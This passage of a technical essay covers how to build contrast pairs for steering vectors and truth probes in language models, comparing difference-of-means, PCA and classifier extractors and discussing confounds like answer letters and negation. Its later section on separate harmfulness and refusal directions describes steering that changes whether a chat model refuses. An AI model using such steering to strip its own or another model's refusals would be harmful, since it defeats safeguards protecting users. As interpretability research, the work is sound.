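But $q$ remains in the estimate. Suppose the concept is truth and the pairs look like "The Nile is in Africa" and "The Nile is not in Africa". Every false statement contains "not", so the estimate is the effect of truth minus the effect of "not". Adding pairs about other rivers wouldn't separate the two effects, but adding new kinds of text would, such as true statements that contain "not".

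The cancellation also requires the effects of topic and formality to be additive. If formality shifts the activation differently for invoices and recipes, the topic's own effect still cancels, but its influence on the formality shift does not. The mean difference then averages the formality shift over the topics in the dataset, so a set with 90 invoices and 10 recipes mostly gives the shift for invoices.

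*One Concept at a Time* (Sood, 2025) proposes matched pairs for social scientists who want to vary only one thing, such as how respectful a message is. Sood accepts that no edit is perfectly minimal and assumes that incidental changes average out over many pairs. That assumption is reasonable for the difference of means, but Sood's estimator is uncentred PCA, and changes that average out in $\mu$ still contribute to $C$.

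Sood also suggests checking for "nuisance leakage" by correlating each pair's change in length, sentiment or topic score with the pair's projection onto the estimated direction. This can catch a property that changes more in some pairs than in others, but not the word "not" in the example above, because a change that is the same in every pair can't correlate with the projection. Computing the average change of each property would catch it.

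### Pairing the same texts differently

Shuffling the negatives changed the result of uncentred PCA in the earlier example, but not the difference of means or the probe. These two stay the same for any set of pairs. If positive $i$ now goes with negative $\pi(i)$, the sum of the differences still contains each text once:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^+ - h_{\pi(i)}^-\right) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i^+ - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i^-.$$

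The probe's training data are pooled activations with labels, and the shuffle changes neither.

PCA is different. Let $M_+$ and $M_-$ be the averages of $hh^\top$ over the positives and the negatives. Multiplying out the new differences gives

$$\mu\mu^\top + C = M_+ + M_- - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^+ h_{\pi(i)}^{-\top} + h_{\pi(i)}^- h_i^{+\top}\right).$$

The last sum depends on which texts are partners. Since $\mu$ is fixed, any change in this sum is a change in $C$.

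Four texts are enough to see the effect. Let the first number in each activation depend on formality and the second on topic:

| | Invoice | Recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | (2, 5) | (2, −5) |
| Informal | (0, 5) | (0, −5) |

Pairing texts on the same topic gives a difference of $(2, 0)$ for both pairs. Pairing the formal invoice with the informal recipe, and the formal recipe with the informal invoice, gives $(2, 10)$ and $(2, -10)$.

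| | Same topic | Different topics |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| $C$ | zero | diag(0, 100) |
| Centred PCA | undefined | (0, 1) |
| Uncentred PCA | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |

Matching improves the difference of means only by changing which texts are used. If someone writes an informal version of every formal text, both sets cover the same topics, and shuffling the pairs afterwards doesn't change the estimate. But if the formal texts come from a law firm and the informal ones from a football forum, the estimate will include the difference between law and football however the texts are paired.

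A researcher who deletes a bad text should also delete its partner. Suppose 50 pairs are about invoices and 50 are about recipes, with formal texts as positives and informal texts as negatives. If a filter removes 20 of the informal recipes, recipes are still 50% of the positives but only 37.5% of the negatives, so the difference in means includes an eighth of the topic direction.

The pairing is worth keeping even if only the mean is needed, because the spread of the differences shows how precise the mean is. In the earlier example, the variance of one coordinate of the differences was 4 for matched pairs and 16 after shuffling. Shuffling doesn't change the mean vector, but an error bar computed from the shuffled file would be twice as wide as it should be.

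### When the answer letter changes too

The multiple-choice pairs of Panickssery and colleagues are about as closely matched as pairs can be, since the two prompts differ only in one token, the answer letter. They argue that this cancels other confounding variables. That is right for everything in the question, but the letter itself can't cancel.

An answer letter can represent a behaviour because its meaning depends on the options above it. To check this, Panickssery and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B Chat an answer letter and let it continue, and the model typically went on to justify that answer. The activation at the letter therefore plausibly reflects both which letter it is and which behaviour the model has just committed to.

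Let $\ell$ be the effect of ending in A rather than B. If A is the target answer, the positive ends in A and the negative in B. If B is the target answer, the letters are the other way round. Leaving out noise, the difference is

$$d_i = b_c + \ell \quad \text{or} \quad d_i = b_c - \ell.$$

If A is the target answer in a share $a$ of the pairs, then

$$\mu = b_c + (2a - 1)\,\ell, \qquad C = 4a(1-a)\,\ell\ell^\top.$$

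| Share with A as target | Difference of means | Centred PCA |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $b_c + \ell$ | undefined |
| 80% | $b_c + 0.6\,\ell$ | direction of $\ell$ |
| 50% | $b_c$ | direction of $\ell$ |

When the letters are balanced, the mean points in exactly the right direction. Centred PCA returns the letter direction for any mixture of the two letters, and still does with noise as long as the letter varies more than anything else in the differences. If $b_c$ and $\ell$ are perpendicular, uncentred PCA on balanced pairs returns whichever is longer.

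The same pairs can also be used to estimate $\ell$. The mean difference is $b_c + \ell$ among the pairs with A as the target and $b_c - \ell$ among the others, so half the difference between the two means is $\ell$. Comparing this vector with the output of PCA would show whether PCA has recovered the letter direction.

Plots of the activations by Panickssery and colleagues fit this description. They found that activations always separate by letter, but separate by behaviour only from about a third of the way through the layers. For refusal in the 7B model, the behavioural clusters were absent at layer 9 and appeared at layer 10. At earlier layers, $\ell$ is presumably already large while $b_c$ is close to zero, so the estimator has little to recover even from perfectly balanced pairs.

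Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that steering works better when the pair differences in the training set have a higher cosine similarity to one another. They suggest that steering is unreliable when the behaviour has no coherent direction. The letter could lower this similarity too. For a large balanced set with $b_c$ perpendicular to $\ell$, the average similarity is

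$$\frac{\|b_c\|^2}{\|b_c\|^2 + \|\ell\|^2},$$

which is only 0.1 if the letter effect is three times as long as the behaviour effect, even though the behaviour has a single direction. Adding or subtracting the estimated $\ell$, so that it drops out of each difference, would separate the two explanations.

A steering vector can work better for one answer letter than another even when the letters are balanced in its training pairs. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested mean-difference vectors on 40 datasets. They randomised which letter marked the target answer, and also "Yes" and "No" where these were the answers, so that the training pairs were evenly split. They added each vector at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured how steeply the model's preference for the target answer rose with strength. On several datasets,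 the preference fell for almost half of the questions. The letter of the target answer often predicted which questions these were. The corrigibility vector worked better when the target answer was B, and a self-awareness vector worked better when it was A.

An interaction between behaviour and letter could produce this result. With balanced letters, the mean difference is the average of two behaviour effects, one for positives and negatives that end in A and one for those that end in B. If these effects differ, the average matches neither exactly. The positions also don't match, since the vector comes from the letter's token but has to act before the model has chosen a letter. Tan and colleagues had already balanced their dataset, and they point out that balancing can't remove the bias.

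### In what sense the mean is optimal

Im and Li prove a theorem that seems to settle the choice of extractor. They look for the vector $v$ that best moves each negative activation onto its partner, as measured by the average squared distance that remains:

$$L(v) = \mathbb{E}\,\|h^+ - h^- - v\|^2.$$

Their theorem says that the difference of means minimises this loss. They prove it by setting the gradient to zero, but splitting the loss into two parts shows more. Write $d - v$ as $(d - \mu) + (\mu - v)$. The cross term averages to zero, which leaves

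$$L(v) = \|\mu - v\|^2 + \operatorname{tr} C,$$

where $\operatorname{tr} C$ is the total variance of the differences over all directions. No choice of $v$ affects $\operatorname{tr} C$, and the other term is zero only for $v = \mu$.

This holds for bad pairs as well as good ones, because the average is the best single guess under squared error. If every positive ends in A, the optimal vector is $b_c + \ell$. If the positives are about law and the negatives about football, the optimal vector steers from football to law. "Optimal" here means that the vector fits the pairs, whatever they contrast.

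The loss also weights every direction in activation space equally, although some directions may hardly affect what the model writes. A vector with a larger squared error could therefore steer better than one with a smaller error.

The theorem is more useful as an argument against a badly aimed vector. Take a unit vector $w$ and give it the best possible strength. The first term of the loss is then

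$$\|\mu\|^2\left(1 - \cos^2\right),$$

where $\cos$ is the cosine similarity between $w$ and $\mu$. If PCA returns a direction perpendicular to $\mu$, no strength brings the negatives any closer to the positives on average.

### Why PCA did badly in the benchmark

Im and Li tested the extractors on seven behaviours with the same model, layer and pairs. They used a validation set to choose a strength between 0.5 and 3 for each vector. One behaviour, one-boxing, is a choice in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about making a decision that someone has already predicted. Each cell of the table shows the percentage of target answers after adding the vector, followed by the percentage after subtracting it.

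| Behaviour | Difference of means | PCA of differences | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 74 / 10 | 48 / 18 | 52 / 14 |
| Corrigibility | 90 / 16 | 68 / 48 | 82 / 34 |
| One-boxing | 64 / 24 | 48 / 40 | 50 / 28 |
| Refusal | 90 / 20 | 64 / 64 | 80 / 48 |
| Self-awareness | 80 / 12 | 32 / 36 | 36 / 16 |
| Survival instinct | 64 / 18 | 58 / 30 | 44 / 26 |
| Wealth seeking | 62 / 28 | 56 / 48 | 54 / 30 |

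The gap between the two numbers measures how much control a vector gives. It is 34 to 74 percentage points for the difference of means, 18 to 48 for the classifier, and at most 30 for PCA, which gives practically no control over refusal and self-awareness.

Centring probably explains part of the poor results. Im and Li write that when all the differences equal the same vector, the first principal component "is not defined". That is true of centred PCA, but uncentred PCA would return that vector. The benchmark therefore seems to run centred PCA on the raw differences, without the sign flips that Zou and colleagues used, which stop centring from removing the mean difference. If so, the poor results are evidence against centring rather than against the original method.

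The answer letters may explain what PCA found instead. Im and Li took their setup and much of their data from Panickssery and colleagues, and neither paper states how often A was the target answer in the extraction pairs. Panickssery and colleagues mention random letters only for two tests of general knowledge and truthfulness. The share affects the mean but hardly affects centred PCA, which returns $\ell$ whether A is the target in 50% or 80% of pairs.

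Two of Im and Li's results fit the letter explanation. In their plot for corrigibility, the positives and negatives differ along a direction nearly perpendicular to the PCA vector, as they would if that vector were the letter direction. They also tried PCA on the activations, ignoring the pairs. For each of the seven behaviours, adding the resulting vector gave an average probability of the target answer within half a percentage point of that from PCA of differences. Since letters always separate the activations, both methods may well have found the letter direction. But two vectors that do very little would also give similar results.

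The answer letters are probably not the whole explanation, because centred PCA of differences also did badly in the open-ended tests. In those tests, the pairs end in the text of an answer instead of a letter, and GPT-4 scored the model's free responses for the target behaviour. Scores differed by 0.22 to 2.66 points between adding and subtracting the difference-of-means vector. With the PCA vector, they never changed by more than 0.14 points in the right direction, and for three behaviours they moved in the wrong direction. Presumably something else varied more than the behaviour did.

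Vector length also complicates the comparison. The PCA vector has length 1 and a strength of at most 3, while the difference of means keeps its natural length. Im and Li note that the classifier's vector for corrigibility pointed in much the same direction as the difference of means but was far shorter. Some of the advantage of the difference of means may therefore come from stronger steering. Rerunning the benchmark with uncentred PCA and equal lengths, and comparing each component with the estimated $\ell$, would show how much each of these causes contributes.

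Even within this benchmark, the classifier beat the difference of means on three of the seven behaviours in the open-ended tests. One was corrigibility, where the classifier changed the score by 7.58 points and the difference of means changed it by 2.28. The difference of means also did harm on multiple-choice questions that the unsteered model already answered in the target way. For corrigibility, it lowered the average probability of the target answer on these questions by 44 percentage points, while the classifier raised it by 11. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it concerns moving negatives onto positives, and the same shift pushes an activation that is already positive past where the positives lie.

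Later comparisons don't support a fixed ranking either. In the EasySteer results on Llama-3.1-8B, PCA beat the difference of means on multiple-choice questions about misconceptions. *SteeringSafety*, a 2026 benchmark with 18 datasets and three models, reports that strong performance depends on what a method is combined with.

### Absent or opposite

The negative of "donating to the food bank was kind" could be "the food bank opens at nine" or "stealing from the food bank was cruel". Both are reasonable choices, but they give different directions.

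Suppose that any moral content shifts the activation by $m$ relative to a neutral text, and that good content then adds $g$ while bad content subtracts $g$. Good texts are then shifted by $m + g$ and bad texts by $m - g$.

| Positives | Negatives | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Neutral | $m + g$ |
| Good | Bad | $2g$ |
| Good and bad equally | Neutral | $m$ |

A good text and a bad text both have moral content, so subtracting one from the other cancels $m$, as it would a shared topic. With $m = (2, 0)$ and $g = (0, 1.5)$, the direction from neutral to good is $(2, 1.5)$ and the direction from bad to good is $(0, 3)$, with a cosine similarity of 0.6. Neither is the direction for the presence of moral content, which has to be estimated using both good and bad texts as positives.

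The choice also affects what happens when a researcher subtracts the vector. Panickssery and colleagues use opposites as negatives, so subtracting their corrigibility vector should make the model refuse changes. If the negatives only lacked the concept, subtracting the vector from a neutral text's activations would move them away from both groups of training texts, and it is hard to say what the result should represent.

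Henry found this problem through human ratings of pairs from a large set. Language models wrote about 250 pairs for each of 17 concepts, and each negative was supposed to be close in meaning to its positive but free of the concept. In the human check, 31 raters gave 540 usable ratings of 180 pairs, and 119 of the pairs (66%) were judged clean. At least 76% of the ratings were favourable for 14 concepts, compared with about 63% for causation and deception and 45% for moral valence. None of the ten moral valence pairs in the check was judged clean, because their negatives were morally bad instead of neutral.

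Each concept had only about 30 ratings. If those ratings were independent, a rate of 76% would have a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so the concepts at 76% are not clearly separated from those at 63%. The result for moral valence is much clearer.

Automated tests don't detect this fault. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026), a companion paper, explains that a probe separates opposites perfectly, and that pairs of opposites still give a stable direction with a causal effect. That direction represents a different contrast from the intended one. In Henry's own causal test, for example, removing a concept's direction reduced the separation between positives and negatives by 66.3% on average, against 0.07% for random directions. But the test measures separation between the same kinds of text that defined the direction, so a direction from bad to good would pass it under the label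 "moral content".

Reading a few pairs can also reveal cruder faults. In Henry's original data, about 72% of the pairs for exfiltration (smuggling data out of a system) had swapped labels. If the other pairs are labeled correctly and the differences are otherwise alike, the mean difference points in the opposite direction and is 44% as long as it would be with correct labels. Henry corrected the labels and extracted the direction again.

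### Pairs that keep the concept fixed

One can also hold the concept fixed and pair two formal texts on different topics, or two informal ones. The concept's contribution then cancels, so the differences reflect only how everything else varies. These differences help identify which nuisance factors have large effects, but no average of them contains $b_c$.

The concept can still be recovered by multiplying the partners' activations instead of subtracting them. Wu, Sun and Yang (2025), in *PCA++*, study pairs that share a signal $s$ and have independent backgrounds $u$ and $u'$:

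$$x = s + u + \varepsilon, \qquad x' = s + u' + \varepsilon'.$$

If all the parts average to zero and are independent of one another, the backgrounds and the noise drop out of the expected product:

$$\mathbb{E}[x x'^\top] = \mathbb{E}[s s^\top].$$

If half of the pairs are formal and half are informal, the centred signal is $\tfrac12 b_c$ or $-\tfrac12 b_c$, so the expected product is $\tfrac14 b_c b_c^\top$. Its leading eigenvector is the formality direction, up to sign.

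Multiplication has a weakness that corresponds to that of contrast pairs. It keeps whatever the partners share, which subtraction would remove. If all the formal texts start with a capital letter and none of the informal ones do, the estimate includes the capital as well as formality, and the result is again $b_c + b_f$.

This method also needs many pairs when the background is strong. Suppose the signal has variance 4 along its direction and the background has variance 400 along another. The background's average product is zero in expectation, but with 100 pairs its size is typically about $400/\sqrt{100} = 40$. When it is positive, it exceeds the signal's 4, so PCA returns the background direction.

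Wu and colleagues fix this by requiring the extracted features to have equal variance and no correlation. This amounts to dividing each direction's shared variance by its total variance. With a noise variance of 1, the signal scores $4/5 = 0.8$ and the background $40/401 \approx 0.1$, so the method chooses the signal. When there are more dimensions than pairs, the total variance is hard to estimate, so they divide only along the leading directions. Their exact error formulas assume normal distributions, uniform noise and a signal perpendicular to the background, but they expect the method to tolerate some overlap between the two.

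### What researchers have proved about pairs

The strongest guarantees for paired data come from work on generative models that produce images from a few hidden numbers, called codes. The aim, called disentanglement, is for each code to control one factor, such as an object's size, shape or color.

Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, split disentanglement into two properties. A code is consistent with size if fixing the code fixes the size, even when the other codes vary. It is restricted to size if changing the code changes only size. A code can have one property without the other. For example, if one code changes only size and another changes both size and color, the first is restricted to size but not consistent with it, because the size can still vary when the first code is fixed.

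"Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees" proves that pairs which share only size guarantee consistency, and that pairs which differ only in size guarantee restrictiveness. Fully disentangling a factor requires both kinds of pair, because each guarantees only its own property. By analogy, ordinary contrast pairs, which differ only in the concept, should help a researcher find a vector that changes the concept and nothing else, which is what steering needs. These pairs can't establish that the vector is the only way to change the concept, which a researcher assumes when deleting the direction to remove the concept.

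The analogy is loose because the theorem relies on assumptions that steering doesn't meet. It assumes that the trained model reproduces the distribution of the pairs exactly and that every factor can be recovered exactly from the image. Taking a difference of means doesn't train such a model. In practice, the two properties were still strongly correlated across 864 models trained on images of simple shapes, even though the training targeted only one of them. Shu and colleagues attribute this correlation to the models themselves, since the pairs don't guarantee it.

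Another of their results applies to imperfect pairs. If one set of pairs changes formality and length, and another changes formality and topic, then training on both sets guarantees restrictiveness for formality, the factor the sets share. Steering vectors have a linear-algebra analogue. If formality and length vary separately in the first set, its differences span the plane of the formality direction $b_c$ and the length direction. The second set's differences likewise span the plane of $b_c$ and the topic direction. If the three directions are linearly independent, the planes meet only along $b_c$. But if formality and length always change together, the first set's differences span only a line, which doesn't contain $b_c$.

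Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, need even less information. They prove that knowing how many factors differ between two images is enough, without knowing which. Their theorem assumes that

- the factors are continuous and independent
- the images depend on the factors through a smooth function with a smooth inverse
- the number of changed factors is known and the same in every pair
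- the data are unlimited, and the model matches their distribution exactly
- for each factor, two random pairs have some chance that it is the only factor both of them hold fixed.

The theorem identifies each factor only up to relabelling and a change of scale, so someone still has to inspect the result to learn which factor is formality and which direction along it is more formal.

The last assumption excludes aliased factors. If formality and capital letters always change together, any pair that holds one fixed also holds the other fixed, so neither can be the only factor held fixed. The assumption also excludes a standard set of matched pairs, because the concept changes in every pair and so is never held fixed. To use this theorem, a researcher would have to change different properties in different pairs and keep the concept fixed in some of them.

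## Crossed designs that vary the concept and the nuisance separately

In pairs such as "The Nile is in Africa" and "The Nile is not in Africa", every false statement contains "not" and no true one does. Two more sentences break this link. "The Nile is in Asia" is false without "not", and "The Nile is not in Asia" is true with it. The four sentences form a crossed design because they cover every combination of truth and negation. This design lets us estimate the effect of truth, the effect of negation, and the interaction between them, and the interaction matters a great deal for truth directions.

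### Main effects and the interaction from four cell means

Let $\tau$ be $+1$ for true statements and $-1$ for false ones, and let the polarity $p$ be $+1$ for affirmative statements and $-1$ for negated ones. Any four cell means fit the model

$$m(\tau, p) = \bar m + \tau\, t_G + p\, b_p + \tau p\, t_P$$

exactly, where $\bar m$ is the average of the four. Write $m_{TA}$ for the mean activation of true affirmative statements, $m_{FN}$ for false negated ones, and so on. Solving for the effects gives

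$$t_G = \tfrac14\big[(m_{TA} - m_{FA}) + (m_{TN} - m_{FN})\big],$$
$$b_p = \tfrac14\big[(m_{TA} + m_{FA}) - (m_{TN} + m_{FN})\big],$$
$$t_P = \tfrac14\big[(m_{TA} - m_{FA}) - (m_{TN} - m_{FN})\big].$$

The main effect of truth is $2t_G$, the change from false to true averaged over both polarities. The main effect of polarity is $2b_p$. The interaction $t_P$ measures how much the truth effect depends on polarity. (With the 0/1 coding used earlier, the average effect $b_c + \tfrac12 b_{cf}$ is $2t_G$, and $b_{cf}$ is $4t_P$.)

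*Shared relations, specific choices* (2026) uses the same algebra for activations and writes the effect of one factor at the two levels of the other as twice the main effect plus or minus the interaction. Here that means

$$m_{TA} - m_{FA} = 2(t_G + t_P), \qquad m_{TN} - m_{FN} = 2(t_G - t_P).$$

For a numerical case, let $t_G = (2, 0)$ and $t_P = (0, 1.5)$, and set $\bar m$ and $b_p$ to zero:

| | Affirmative | Negated |
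|---|---|---|
| True | (2, 1.5) | (2, −1.5) |
| False | (−2, −1.5) | (−2, 1.5) |
| True minus false | (4, 3) | (4, −3) |

The average of the two differences is $(4, 0)$. A researcher with only affirmative statements would get $(4, 3)$ instead. Projecting onto that direction puts true and false affirmative statements 5 apart but negated ones only 1.4 apart, because

$$\frac{(4, 3)\cdot(4, -3)}{5} = \frac{16 - 9}{5} = 1.4.$$

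The averaged direction separates both kinds of statement by 4. It does slightly worse than the affirmative direction on affirmative statements and much better on negated ones.

### The truth and polarity model

Early classifiers that read truth from activations often failed as soon as a statement contained "not". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained this failure with nearly the same model. They took six topics, such as the locations of cities and the symbols of chemical elements, and inserted "not" into every statement to make six more datasets. For statement $j$ in dataset $i$, they approximate the activation as

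$$a_{ij} = m_i + \tau_{ij}\, t_G + \tau_{ij}\, p_i\, t_P,$$

where $m_i$ is the mean activation of the dataset. Each dataset has one topic and one polarity, so $m_i$ absorbs the topic's effect and also the main effect of polarity. They then find $t_G$ and $t_P$ by least squares, using equal numbers of statements from each dataset.

If all the statements are affirmative, $p_i$ is always 1, so the columns for $\tau$ and $\tau p$ in the design matrix are identical. The two effects are then aliased, and only $t_G + t_P$ can be estimated. With only negated statements, the estimable quantity is $t_G - t_P$.

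Bürger and colleagues fitted the directions in Llama 3 8B on five topics and tested them on the sixth. The direction $t_G$ classified both polarities well. The direction $t_P$ did well on affirmative statements but scored near zero on negated ones because it got almost all of them backwards. A classifier built on $t_G$ and a polarity direction averaged 93.9% accuracy on new topics, and plain logistic regression on the same data averaged 94.5%. The crossed data therefore seem to matter more for new topics than the classifier's special form. That form helped more with statements joined by "and" or "or", where the classifier scored 75.1% and logistic regression 70.2%.

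Marks and Tegmark had already found that probes generalised better when trained on statements together with their opposites. When they added negated city statements to affirmative ones, most of the improvement was on negated Spanish translations. But adding "smaller than" comparisons to "larger than" ones also helped, although neither kind contains "not" and both look very different from the test statements.

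Marks and Tegmark's steering results were mixed. In the same false-to-true test, adding the negated city statements raised the mean vector's score from 0.77 to 0.85 in the 13B model and from 0.58 to 0.81 in the 70B model. Adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements lowered the score from 0.71 to 0.26 in the 13B model, which they call surprising because the same change made the probes more accurate. The length of the vector may explain the drop. In the 13B model, the two kinds of comparison separate true from false along opposite directions, so their differences largely cancel and leave a short average. In the 70B model, both kinds separate true from false along a common direction, and the score hardly changed (0.67 and 0.66).

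### What the interaction could stand for

The name "polarity direction" for $t_P$ invites a misunderstanding. The direction from negated to affirmative statements is $b_p$, whereas $t_P$ points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones. It is hard to see why a language model would need such a quantity, but Marks and Tegmark suggest a simple candidate, which is close association between words such as "Beijing" and "China":

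| Statement | Truth $\tau$ | Polarity $p$ | $\tau p$ | Closely associated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing is in China | +1 | +1 | +1 | yes |
| Beijing is in Peru | −1 | +1 | −1 | no |
| Beijing is not in Peru | +1 | −1 | −1 | no |
| Beijing is not in China | −1 | −1 | +1 | yes |

The last two columns agree in every row, so no analysis of these four cells can distinguish an interaction between truth and negation from a main effect of association. Similarly, the correlation between the probability of the text and its truth in Llama 2 70B was 0.85 for affirmative statements about cities and −0.63 for their negations.

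Statements that break the pattern could separate the two explanations. "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is false and affirmative, but its words are closely associated. Its negation, "Sydney is not the capital of Australia", is true. "A banana is a berry" is true in botany, although its words are not closely associated, and its negation is false. These four statements fill the cells that the Beijing statements leave empty.

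None of this affects $t_G$. Association is equally common among the true and false statements in the table, so averaging over the two polarities cancels it.

### The interaction changes from layer to layer

The dot product of the two truth effects is

$$2(t_G + t_P) \cdot 2(t_G - t_P) = 4\left(\|t_G\|^2 - \|t_P\|^2\right),$$

so the angle between them depends on which of $t_G$ and $t_P$ is longer. The two effects point in opposing directions when $t_P$ is longer, are perpendicular when the lengths are equal, and move towards a common direction as $t_G$ comes to dominate. This is the sequence that Marks and Tegmark saw from the early to the late layers of Llama 2 13B, using city statements and their negations.

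Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, measured the lengths more directly in Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 7, $t_P$ explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and $t_G$ about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues studied, each explained about 33%. By the middle layers, $t_G$ dominated. Between layers 4 and 10, probes trained on affirmative city statements were nearly perfect on new affirmative statements but misclassified almost all the negated ones. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a transition inside the model, not a general property of truth.

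A researcher who can choose the layer can therefore reduce the interaction without changing the prompts. They still need all four cells to find that layer. They couldn't find it from accuracy on new affirmative statements, which was already close to perfect at layer 4.

The lengths also decide what PCA finds. If half of the true-minus-false pairs are affirmative and half are negated, the matrix for uncentred PCA is

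$$\mu\mu^\top + C = 4\left(t_G t_G^\top + t_P t_P^\top\right).$$

In the numerical case this is $\operatorname{diag}(16, 9)$, and PCA returns $t_G$. With a $t_P$ longer than 2, it would return $t_P$.

Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, ran this experiment on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model. The truth effects for affirmative and negated statements had a cosine similarity of −0.415. If the two effects are equally long, $t_P$ is about 1.6 times as long as $t_G$, so uncentred PCA should find $t_P$. The leading direction did match $t_P$, with a cosine similarity of 0.959, compared with 0.157 for $t_G$. Vicidomini presents this as a way to recover $t_P$ without polarity labels, which is fair. But the result is a failure for anyone who wanted a truth direction, and the difference of means over the same pairs would have avoided it.

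Vicidomini also evaluated directions by AUROC, the chance that a random true statement scores above a random false one. The affirmative direction had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative facts and 0.079 on negated ones, while $t_G$ reached 0.954 on the negated ones.

### Harmfulness and refusal

Truth and negation are easy to cross because the researcher writes both into the prompt. Harmfulness and refusal are harder to cross because developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, so ordinary data consist almost entirely of refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones. If $b_h$ is the effect of harmfulness and $b_r$ the effect of refusal, the difference of means between these two cells estimates $b_h + b_r$. Researchers have often treated the result as a direction for both.

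In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) also collected prompts for the two rare cells, harmless requests that the model refuses and harmful ones that it answers. They recorded activations at the last token of the request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the fixed markers that close the user's turn. They computed two cluster centres from the ordinary cells, then checked which centre each rare prompt was closer to.

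At the last token of the request, harmful requests lay closer to the harmful cluster even when the model answered them. At the last token of the prompt, requests were grouped by whether the model answered or refused, so answered harmful requests lay closer to answered harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues therefore take the harmfulness direction from the last token of the request, as the difference between the harmful and harmless cluster centres, and the refusal direction from the last token of the prompt. In Llama 2, the two directions have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

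Under the additive model, the cluster test identifies whether harmfulness ($b_h$) or refusal ($b_r$) has the longer effect at each token, but it doesn't show that the shorter effect is zero. If the centre for answered harmless requests is $b_0$, the centre for refused harmful ones is $b_0 + b_h + b_r$. An answered harmful request lies at $b_0 + b_h$ on average, at a distance of $\|b_h\|$ from the first centre and $\|b_r\|$ from the second, so it is closer to the harmful cluster whenever $b_h$ is longer than $b_r$. If $b_h$ is three times as long as $b_r$ and perpendicular to it, the difference between the two ordinary clusters still has a cosine similarity of 0.95 to $b_h$, so the remaining error may be small enough to ignore.

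All four cells at one token allow a direct estimate of harmfulness, without any assumption about which token represents what:

$$\tfrac12\big(m_{\text{harmful, refused}} - m_{\text{harmless, refused}}\big) + \tfrac12\big(m_{\text{harmful, answered}} - m_{\text{harmless, answered}}\big).$$

Zhao and colleagues also found good evidence that the two directions have different effects. They appended a question to each request, asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction usually left it at "No".

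This result is weaker evidence that the refusal direction doesn't change the model's judgement of harm, because "No" is also a refusal word. A commenter on the forum post *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* raised a similar point, and the reply was that the refusal direction mostly encodes a signal to output refusal words. In the slides by Zhao and colleagues, adding the refusal direction to a harmful request changed "Certainly" to "No", which fits this reading.

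Another difficulty with this design is that the researcher can't choose whether the model refuses, as they can choose whether a prompt contains "not". The harmful requests that the model answers may be milder than the ones it refuses, or the model may have failed to detect that they were harmful. Either way, the rare cell differs from the ordinary one in more than refusal. The clusters at the last token of the request suggest that the model does detect the harm in a typical request, but they aren't evidence against a moderate difference in severity.

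### Empty cells, rare cells and how to average

Filling three of the four cells doesn't always help. Suppose a researcher has true and false affirmative statements and adds true negated ones. The researcher can still compare true with false at a fixed polarity only among the affirmative statements, so the estimate stays at $(4, 3)$. Three cells also cannot reveal the interaction.

For harmfulness and refusal, a third cell of harmless requests that the model refuses is more useful. It separates the two effects, as the third cell did for formality and capital letters, and the researcher does not have to collect any harmful answers. The same reservation about interactions applies.

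Unequal cells cause a different problem. Suppose that 90% of the true statements are affirmative, and so are 90% of the false ones. Polarity is then perfectly balanced between the positives and the negatives, and the bias formula for the additive model gives no error. With an interaction, however, the difference of means is

$$0.9 \times (4, 3) + 0.1 \times (4, -3) = (4, 2.4),$$

which has a cosine similarity of 0.86 to $t_G$. Balance between the two sides removes the main effect of a nuisance factor. Only equal weights for its levels remove the interaction.

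The remedy is again to estimate the effect at each level separately and give the levels equal weight, whatever the cell sizes. If each activation has independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in every coordinate, the average truth effect has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{4}\left(\frac{1}{n_{TA}} + \frac{1}{n_{FA}} + \frac{1}{n_{TN}} + \frac{1}{n_{FN}}\right).$$

| Affirmative, true and false | Negated, true and false | Total | Variance |
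|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 | 200 | $0.020\,\sigma^2$ |
| 90 and 90 | 10 and 10 | 200 | $0.056\,\sigma^2$ |
| 100 and 100 | 10 and 10 | 220 | $0.055\,\sigma^2$ |
| 90 and 90 | 20 and 20 | 220 | $0.031\,\sigma^2$ |

Twenty more prompts in the common cells achieve almost nothing, and the same twenty in the rare cells nearly halve the variance.

Equal weights are not always right, because the weights should reflect the text that the researcher wants to steer rather than which statements were easiest to collect. If nine tenths of that text is affirmative, $(4, 2.4)$ is the average effect for the text and may be the better vector. The same choice applies to topics. Bürger and colleagues had 1,496 city statements and only 164 about animals, and they took equal numbers from each topic because some features correlate with truth within a single topic. Even after they removed $t_G$ and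 $t_P$ from the activations, true and false city statements remained linearly separable.

### Many nuisance factors

Crossing a concept with three two-level nuisance factors takes 16 cells, and crossing it with six takes 128. A fractional design uses only some of these cells, chosen so that the unwanted effects still cancel. A sensible fractional design for steering vectors uses a fraction of the nuisance combinations, with a positive and a negative prompt for each.

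With formality as the concept, four combinations of three nuisance factors are enough:

| Capital letter $x_1$ | Length $x_2$ | Setting $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|
| yes (+1) | long (+1) | work (+1) |
| yes (+1) | short (−1) | private (−1) |
| no (−1) | long (+1) | private (−1) |
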